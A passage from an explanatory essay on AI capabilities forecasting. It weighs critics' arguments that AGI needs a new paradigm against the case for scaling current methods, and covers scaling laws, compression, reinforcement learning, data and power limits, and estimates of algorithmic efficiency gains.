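Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental problem. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, only more so. That might explain why a model can do well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

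People learn from far less data than large models do. A fifteen-year-old who has heard ten million words a year has heard 150 million, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens, about ten thousand times as many. One explanation is that people inherit abilities from evolution that models have to learn from data. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people probably have a better learning method. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

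Sutskever said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He has opinions about what principle is missing, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He expects value functions to become more useful, since a typical reasoning model learns nothing from a long attempt until it has produced a final answer. But he thinks they would only make learning more efficient, and that anything they can do could be done without them. He cites human learning as evidence that a better method exists, although he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

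His claim is difficult to assess because nobody outside the company can examine the alternative. Inefficient learning may also matter less than he thinks. A data centre can run 10,000 hours of practice for every skill, which no person has time to do, so a machine that learns inefficiently might still match people at most jobs. This would work best where there is plenty of data or a good simulator, and badly in a new company or a new field of science, where there is little to practise on.

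Sutskever imagines building something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He points out that even a human is not an AGI if the term means someone who can already do everything. He would be wrong about current methods if a model trained with them learned recently invented skills about as well as people do from the same amount of practice.

### Searching for short programs

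François Chollet regards intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a high level of skill is not enough to demonstrate it. A chess program that needed millions of games to become good may be no more intelligent, in his sense, than one that never played. Chollet has spent years trying to test for this efficiency. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and has to apply it. When ARC Prize launched a competition based on the puzzles in 2024, its founders described brute-force search as a demonstration of skill but not of intelligence.

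Chollet (2025) wrote in *François Chollet*, a conference talk abstract, that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The reason is how networks represent what they learn. Envisioning's *Symbolic Descent* explains that they approximate a function with an enormous number of parameters, and that the result is often brittle outside the range of the training data. For example, a network that has seen the squares of the numbers from 1 to 100 may reproduce them perfectly and still be badly wrong about the square of 1,000, whereas the program "multiply the number by itself" gives the right answer for any number.

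Chollet therefore wants machines to look for the shortest program that captures the data. A standard way to make this precise is to choose the program P that minimises

length(P) + length(data given P)

where the second part is whatever someone would still have to write down after running the program. This penalises a program that simply lists all the examples, as well as one that is short but gets many of them wrong.

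The difficulty is finding the program. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. Ordinary training methods don't directly help, because they rely on small adjustments and there is nothing halfway between two instructions. But if a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible instructions at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a laboratory called Ndea with roughly this plan, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In early 2025 Turing Post described program search as complementing deep learning rather than replacing it. Chollet has since become more ambitious. In April 2026 Ndea quoted him as saying the laboratory was building "An alternative to Deep Learning itself", which he calls symbolic descent.

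One reply is that language models can already write a program, run it, look at the result and try again. A model with a coding tool is therefore a kind of program searcher, and it came out of deep learning. According to Summify's summary of one of Chollet's talks, coding agents succeed because of checkable rewards such as software tests. If that is the whole explanation, these agents should struggle wherever no such reward exists.

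Chollet deserves credit for tying the claim to a public test, but the test has changed as models have improved. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, measures how efficiently a system explores an unfamiliar interactive environment. In 2025 Chollet wrote, as quoted by Willison, that passing the first version showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but was little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence. His position is consistent, since passing a test can be necessary without being sufficient, but it means that no single version can refute him. Stronger evidence against his view would be a system built by current methods that needed no more attempts than people on new kinds of task, including tasks that Chollet did not design.

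### Joining symbols to networks

Gary Marcus also wants symbolic methods, but he would combine them with neural networks. A symbolic operation applies a rule to variables, whatever their values. For example, a bank's software can subtract a withdrawal from any balance, including one that has never occurred before. A network that learned subtraction from examples isn't guaranteed to give the right answer for numbers it hasn't seen.

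In a September 2025 essay quoted by Simanaitis (2025), Marcus says that "neurosymbolic" AI would bridge neural networks with older techniques that draw on logic, algebra and programming. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that AI needs more than scaling, because large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. They think neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path, but they also call the field a "broad church", so the strength of their claim depends on which methods count as neurosymbolic.

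On the loosest definition, a language model that can run Python is a neurosymbolic system. Marcus may accept that definition, since he wrote an article whose title says the reasoning models o3 and Grok 4 "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI (listed in Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models*, 2025). In a conversation at the World Science Festival, he said it had always been obvious that more data would improve language models but would not be enough for AGI. He has a point, since developers did add tools. But if the missing ingredient is a Python interpreter, current methods already include it, so it gives no reason to think AGI needs a new paradigm.

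His more demanding claim, reported by Marketplace in December 2025, is that people should program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms. One such rule might be that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. This would be a real departure from current practice. The claim would be refuted if a network learned such rules from data and applied them as reliably as hand-written code does. The claim that networks need symbolic software at all would be refuted if a model could do long exact calculations and logical deductions without an external program.

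### A cheap and sudden successor

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a much sharper break. In a 2025 interview with Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he predicted that language models would plateau and be followed by "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. Any difference between the outcome and the estimate trains both, much as δ does in Sutton's agent.

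Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered, and that the human brain proves it exists. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he wrote that the future paradigm would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to get from random weights to AGI. More text and larger clusters would therefore do little to bring it about. But once somebody found the algorithm, progress could be extremely fast, because researchers would need so little compute to run and improve it. He also sees some support for this in the history of efficiency gains in language models.

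In a later interview, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes still described brain-like AGI as a "qualitatively different next-generation AI". The interviewer had contacted him again after being surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become.

Several people who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* thought a sudden arrival was unlikely. One noted that a short guide could explain most of how a modern language model works, yet researchers still needed years to develop one. Developers might also combine a brain-like algorithm with language models or with more imitation, which would make the transition smoother. Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists have searched for the brain's core algorithm. That algorithm may also have been found already. A third commenter quoted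 the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

The human brain may also rely more on training data than it appears to. In his argument with Sutton, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate the last. A machine that learns as well as one human brain might likewise need a great deal of human knowledge before it could do anything remarkable. Otherwise it would have to repeat thousands of years of discovery, which might take many copies and a lot of compute, even if each copy needed little.

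Byrnes could be right that current methods lack a necessary ingredient even if he is wrong about how fast AI would improve once it had that ingredient. If systems descended from language models went on to do original science and run organisations for years without a plateau, AGI would not need his algorithm. If brain-like AI worked but improved slowly, with large clusters and many rounds of engineering, only his prediction of a sudden takeoff would have failed.

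### Where the critics disagree

All six think that scaling up language models will not be enough, but they would keep very different amounts of the current approach.

| Researcher | What would stay | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Neural networks that learn from raw data | Prediction of tokens and pixels |
| Sutton | Neural networks and reinforcement learning | Human text as the foundation, and fixed weights |
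| Sutskever | Deep learning | An undisclosed part of how models learn |
| Marcus | Neural networks for recognising patterns | Reliance on networks for rules and logic |
| Chollet | Perhaps networks as a guide to the search | Networks as the main way to represent knowledge |
| Byrnes | Reinforcement learning | Dependence on human data and huge amounts of compute |

Some of these proposals conflict. Scientific American reported in 2025 that LeCun had called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton told the same reporters that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake", citing his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which warns against building human knowledge into AI. Marcus and Sutton both reject the language model as a complete solution, but if Marcus is right that people should write in some of the rules, Sutton is wrong about how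 to build AGI.

They also expect human-level AI to arrive in different ways. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. Sutton and Javed have a twelve-step research plan. They warn that new methods will probably perform worse than language models before they perform better, and Javed thinks the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. He may be right, but for a few years it would be hard to tell a promising new paradigm from a failed one. Byrnes expects much less warning before human-level AI arrives.

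The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a new paradigm than it first appears, because their complaints overlap much more than their solutions do. LeCun and Sutton both want machines that learn the consequences of actions and use them to plan. Sutton and Sutskever both want machines that learn on the job, and Sutskever, Chollet and Byrnes all think that people learn far more from far less data. Current models could have these weaknesses even if none of the six critics has found the right solution. Not every solution would require a revolution in Kuhn's sense, either. LeCun's and Sutton's would replace the language model but keep deep learning, and the loosest version of Marcus's already exists.

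## The view that current methods are enough

People who think current methods are enough expect AGI to come from large pretrained networks, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, as compute grows and each of these methods steadily improves. Sarma and colleagues call the most confident of them "scaling maximalists" and cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

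Current methods could be enough in two ways. They might produce AGI directly, or they might produce systems so good at programming and research that those systems invent whatever else AGI needs. Amodei relies partly on the indirect route, since he expects each generation of models to help build a better one. Someone who believes only in the indirect route could agree with LeCun or Sutton that AGI needs a new paradigm and still expect AGI soon, because AI systems would search for that paradigm. Most arguments that current methods are enough, however, concern the direct route.

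### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. For compute it has this form:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody could guess a stranger's phone number from the words before it. The remaining term is the avoidable loss.

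Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.5, the avoidable loss of today's largest model is 1.0, and b is 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The law then gives:

| Compute, relative to today | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss. Progress never stops, but halving the avoidable loss takes about a million times as much compute.

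Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, points out that OpenAI used these laws to predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of its compute.

But no known law predicts a model's abilities from its loss. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on one surprising step that takes a single token. If a new model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0045. Yet the new model will probably find the step, which the old one would almost certainly miss. When OpenAI published its loss figures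 in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this remark and notes how little loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Abilities improved a great deal over much of that period. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on a set of tests based on a theory of human cognition, according to Sarma and colleagues.

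Patel's sceptic adds that models already predict text better than people do, so low loss can't be what makes people intelligent. A supporter of the sufficiency view can accept this, because the view requires only that a model can't reach a very low loss without learning most of what people know how to do. Patel himself thought that a model which reached the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive work. He may well be right, but in the example above a model with a million times today's compute would still be only halfway to that loss.

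### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known historical argument for relying on scale. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but as compute became cheaper, a more general method that could use it did better. Many chess researchers had wanted programs to reason about the game as strong players do, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features overtook programs that used features designed by people. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning,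 the two methods that seemed to keep improving with more compute.

Language is a more recent example. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and now chairman of Google DeepMind, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 3 December 2026 that he had once expected language to be much harder, because he thought a system would first need a deep understanding of abstract concepts. He now says it was easier than he had expected, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

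The lesson may also apply to biology. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain its size. Deutsch supposes that humans differ from chimpanzees by a single idea. The finding makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two brains can have the expected number of neurons and still work differently.

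The bitter lesson is strong evidence against systems built mainly from hand-written rules, but much weaker evidence for language models. Sutton thinks language models depend too heavily on human knowledge because they start from human text. Faster computers were important to past successes, but the general methods that used them were often new. The kind of search Deep Blue used for chess in 1997 did not work well for Go, which has far more possible moves and positions that are much harder to evaluate. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players by combining a different kind of search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

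### Training a better compressor

Pachocki says that most AI techniques use one process, training a compressor. If he is right, that would explain why a single simple objective has produced systems that can translate, program and do mathematics.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the exact relationship between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token the probability p, storing that token takes

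−log₂ p bits

A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. Anyone running the same model can recover the text by using the stored bits to correct its predictions. The average number of bits per token is the pretraining loss in different units, so lowering the loss is the same as compressing the text further.

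*tufazip* (He, 2026) compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia into about 105 million, or 0.84 bits per eight-bit byte. The program contains a small transformer that keeps learning as it processes the file. The decoder repeats this learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the final weights. In September 2026 the program took second place on a compression benchmark more than twenty years old.

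None of this yet shows that a good compressor is intelligent. The argument for that claim is that understanding something is often the shortest way to describe it. A list of every eclipse for the next thousand years is long, but someone who knows the laws of motion and the current positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun can calculate it. In the same way, Patel's believer argues that the best compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of the physics. There is some direct evidence that prediction can produce this kind of structure. Researchers trained a transformer on records of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board, and found that they could reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal activations.

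Chollet could accept much of this, since he also wants machines to find short descriptions of data, though he would count the length of the program as part of what they should minimise. The total of 105 million bytes includes the decoder and the transformer's initial weights. Pretraining loss leaves out the size of the model, so a network with trillions of weights can score well without having found a short description of the data. Developers measure loss on text the model has not seen, so memorisation alone is a poor explanation for a good score. But a good score does not show that the model has found the simplest rule, or that its rule will work on very different problems.

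Patel's sceptic also argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing relativity afterwards did not make him more intelligent. If training does the compressing, the finished network may only be the result, like a textbook that someone else wrote. This objection is reasonable for a model that recalls what it learned in training, but less persuasive for one that works out a new proof during a long chain of reasoning, because the proof was not in the training data.

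### Building on pretraining with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's models improved substantially from 2023 to late 2025, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz attributes this progress almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models. This may seem at odds with the idea that pretraining is the core of modern AI, but supporters of the view that current methods are enough reply that the later stages work because of what pretraining has already done.

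Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. When a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries, which gives training a success to reinforce. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, that chance falls to about one in 10,000, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Better pretraining increases the number of problems the model solves often enough to learn from. In 2023, Patel's believer said that the success rate should then rise from 1% to 10% and then to 90%, after which developers move on to a longer task that the improved model can occasionally do.

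Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work similarly. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge.

In 2023 Patel's sceptic complained that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities a model already had, and that nobody had shown it could add new ones. Results since then have undercut that complaint, at least in mathematics. One can still call a proof latent in a model that would have stumbled on it once in a million attempts, but under such a broad definition, bringing out latent abilities might be all that AGI requires.

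The harder problem is checking the answers. A program can check a formal proof in minutes, but the only reliable check on a new drug is a trial that may take years. Hassabis said at MIT that fields with checkable answers would see breakthroughs first and that the physical sciences would still need experiments. Patel's believer hoped that models could judge their own work, since judging an argument is usually easier than inventing one. This is often true of code and mathematics. But in a business strategy or a theory of history, a persuasive mistake may be as hard to recognise as to avoid, and a model that trains on its own judgements could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

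### One or two more advances

Hassabis holds a weaker version of the view that current methods are enough. He expects them to make up most of an AGI but thinks one or two additions may be needed. He has repeated this through 2026 while shortening his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

In January, Demis Hassabis told a podcast that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs, according to the summary *Demis Hassabis* (2026). In the same conversation, he said continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). By May he was less sure that anything was missing. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a summary of two interviews from that month, reports his view that pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chains of thought would almost certainly be part of the final system, with a 50% chance that it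 would also need one or two key breakthroughs. He listed continual learning, long-range reasoning and memory as open problems. He compared very long contexts to duct tape, because even a million tokens hold only about twenty minutes of live video. He thinks a better solution would resemble how the brain replays experiences during sleep and consolidates what it has learned.

In October, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis had cut his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3. He sets a high standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) mentions that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics available before Einstein could arrive at relativity. At MIT in December,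 he named two remaining gaps: models are inconsistent, doing very well on some hard tasks and then making elementary mistakes, and they lack real originality. He said that coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it.

Some of these statements, read literally, belong to the missing-ingredient view. Hassabis has said that scaling alone is unlikely to be enough, and his list of problems overlaps with Sutton's. But he expects large pretrained models to remain the core of any AGI, as Tech Defused reports, while LeCun and Sutton would start from something else.

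The positions differ in practice on whether developers could add the missing advance to an existing model. If someone invents a memory system that lets a pretrained language model learn a job over several months, Hassabis will have been right about what was missing and that it could be added to existing models. If only systems that start from random weights can learn this way, as Javed expects, the critics will have been right, even though both sides called the problem "continual learning". Hassabis's most recent complaint, that current systems are inconsistent and lack originality, is harder to classify because it describes symptoms that more training, a better memory or an entirely different kind of system might fix.

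### Running out of data and power

Scaling could also stop before it reaches AGI because developers run out of something. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a transformer is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Developers usually get the lowest loss for their compute by increasing both at about the same rate, so a hundred times more compute calls for about ten times more text. In 2023 Patel's sceptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper reliably would need 10³⁵ FLOP and about 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. The sceptic also thought that high-quality text would run out in 2024.

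Pretraining has kept improving since then, and Cotra and Denain found that progress has recently sped up at OpenAI. Developers can reuse text, train on images and video, generate synthetic data or find ways for models to learn more from each token. But the supply of human writing is still a limit. Hassabis compares the internet to oil that people happened to discover just when they needed fuel. The comparison also suggests that nobody should expect to find another source like it.

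Power is a harder problem because better data does not supply electricity. Training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At the lower rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Suppose chips each year do 1.4 times as many operations per unit of energy as the year before, and training runs stay the same length. A run that draws 100 megawatts today would then need about 19,000 megawatts in five years, roughly the output of nineteen large nuclear reactors. In the scaling example above, that thousandfold increase in compute would remove only 29% of the avoidable loss. In April 2026, Hassabis named compute as the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reports.

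Patel's believer responds to the data shortage by arguing that if a larger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind, the basic method must be right. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks language models are a dead end. But a method that needs more text than people have written, or more electricity than anyone will generate, is not enough in practice, which is what matters for forecasting AGI. The view that current methods are enough therefore depends on software progress as well as larger data centres.

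### What would count as being wrong

The view that current methods are enough risks becoming impossible to refute. In 2022, "current methods" mostly meant larger pretraining runs followed by some training on human preferences. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, long reasoning and tools, and supporters now count these as part of the same approach. This is reasonable, because the additions kept the network and its pretraining. But if developers add continual learning in 2027 and a new kind of memory in 2028, and supporters then say that current methods were enough all along, the claim will be uninformative.

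The indirect version is even harder to refute, because its supporters can count it as a success if machines built with current methods invent a completely different paradigm. They would have to accept some other result as a failure, such as AI systems doing most AI research for several years without getting much closer to AGI.

A supporter of the direct version could fix the problem by specifying today's methods and saying in advance which changes would count as ordinary improvements. Better data, larger networks and more efficient transformers would presumably count. A system that reached AGI without pretraining on human data, as Byrnes expects, would then refute the view. A new learning method would also refute it if the method could do important things that no pretrained model could, and developers were unable to add it to a pretrained model.

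Supporters could also accept failures as evidence against their view even if no rival method had succeeded. Loss might stop falling with more compute while still well above the estimated irreducible level. Or it might keep falling while some necessary ability, such as learning a new job over several months, stayed about the same through several generations of models.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If models reach that range and little changes, his argument will look considerably weaker. The prediction would be a better test of his argument if he had named the abilities, because almost any impressive result could be called transformative afterwards.

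If Hassabis's October forecast hasn't come true by October 2029, that will show only that he was wrong about the timing. His figure of "one or two" breakthroughs can be tested only if people agree on what counts as a breakthrough. Otherwise, someone could keep the total low by calling a third one engineering.

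## How fast AI software improves and what the figures measure

Better software lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, so shortages of chips and electricity may matter less than they seem to. The size of this effect depends on how fast the compute needed for a capability falls. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $400,000 in five years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and $1,000 if it fell tenfold a year. Researchers have proposed both rates, but the evidence for either is weak.

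### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains one kind of model at several sizes and plots capability against training compute, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The points usually lie near a straight line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

capability = k × ln(C) + b

C is the training compute, k is how steeply capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the software. Better software raises b by some amount Δb, which moves the line up or, equivalently, to the left. If the new software needs G times less compute to match the old model, then

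k × ln(C) + b = k × ln(C / G) + b + Δb

and solving for G gives

G = exp(Δb / k)

Effective compute is the amount of compute the baseline software would have needed to perform as well. It equals G × C, where G is the new software's efficiency relative to the baseline and C is the compute actually used. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with software four times as efficient as the baseline has 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

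According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become roughly two to six times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two suggests that effective compute grows ten to thirty times a year. But this assumes that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the factor varies with scale, no single number describes the efficiency gain.

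### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to choose a fixed level of capability, such as a particular test score, and find the models that reached it with less and less compute over the years. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of software progress. Each line is usually drawn through only a handful of models, according to a researcher writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Some lines give absurd rates, including 30,000 and 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

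Single comparisons between models can be more believable. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Epoch researcher estimated how much more compute the older GPT models would have needed to match its score, and calculated that software improved two to five times a year.

The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues first had to put systems from different years on one scale, because tests that challenge a new model are hopeless for an old one. They took 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. They then estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ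 mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

G = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The individual families give very different answers:

| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

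With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the improvement and software for more. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in k also produces a very large error in G. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

### Why the estimates run from 1.1 to 300

Across the pretraining studies that the Epoch researcher collected, the error bars for yearly software improvement run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Much of this uncertainty comes from missing data. Both methods require each model's release date, capability and training compute, and developers often keep the compute secret.

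The statistical models also make doubtful assumptions. One of the Epoch researcher's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Laboratories clearly differ in software quality. In September 2026 the start-up Magic announced, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about fifty times less compute. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, that gap would equal more than two years of progress, even though both models date from the same year.

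Some of the best-known figures also measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving about every eight months. That estimate covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The Epoch researcher's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. That guess includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, for which there is too little public data to estimate a trend.

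Aaron Scher estimates that once some model has a capability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of about 60 a year. This is a rate for catching up, which is easier than going first because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The follower's total also leaves out the compute that went into the leader's model. A rate of 60 for followers and a much lower one for leaders could therefore both be correct.

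"Several times a year" is a fair summary of these estimates. Anyone who uses a more exact figure in a forecast should show how the forecast changes if that figure is three times too high or too low.

### An old invention that looks like new progress

GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3. If software became ten times more efficient each year, it should have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The Epoch researcher found such a large gain hard to believe and looked for other explanations.

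Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the known inventions directly. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the measured gain over the pre-transformer baseline was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying them together. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed below 100 times, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated about 22,000 times.

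Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with the compute used. According to the Epoch newsletter, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

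If the gain follows a power law, those two points determine it:

gain(C) = 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)ᵖ

p = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

At 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of a notable model in 2024, the formula gives about 14,000, while the paper's total was over 20,000. The difference is small for an extrapolation to about three million times the compute of the larger measurement. If that measurement had been 29 instead of 26, the formula would have given about 25,000.

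A later version of the paper has a lower total. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues now account for a gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they count | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers realised they had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. That mistake also reduced efficiency more at larger scales. So two changes, neither of them recent, account for 88% of the gain.

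This is how a single invention can look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. With p at 0.42, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by

4.1⁰·⁴² ≈ 1.8 times a year

even if nobody had invented anything since 2017. A researcher who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would report that software was improving by 80% a year. The later version of the paper puts this apparent growth at 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models shows no growth at all.

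Some software progress would therefore stop if compute stopped growing. How much would stop depends on what developers compare their models with. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies test new methods every few months against their own recent ones. Compute grows little in that time, so the growing advantage of an old invention adds little to the measured rate. If a company finds a threefold gain over its previous recipe at today's scale, the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM can't explain it.

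However, a serious weakness of the experiments is that the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the projected gain depends heavily on the LSTM's exponent. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but made no comparable effort with LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more reliable than any estimate of that advantage at 10²³ FLOP.

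### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to replace language models, checked these ideas against a real project. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes offers a possible breakdown:

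| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations for particular hardware and settings | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The last three factors multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year for seven years. Better learning algorithms alone account for about 26% a year. Byrnes presents the factors as a plausible story and did not measure them separately.

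The optimisations include keeping every chip busy and storing numbers with fewer bits. They save money without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on FLOP mostly leaves them out. Their gains are also limited, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

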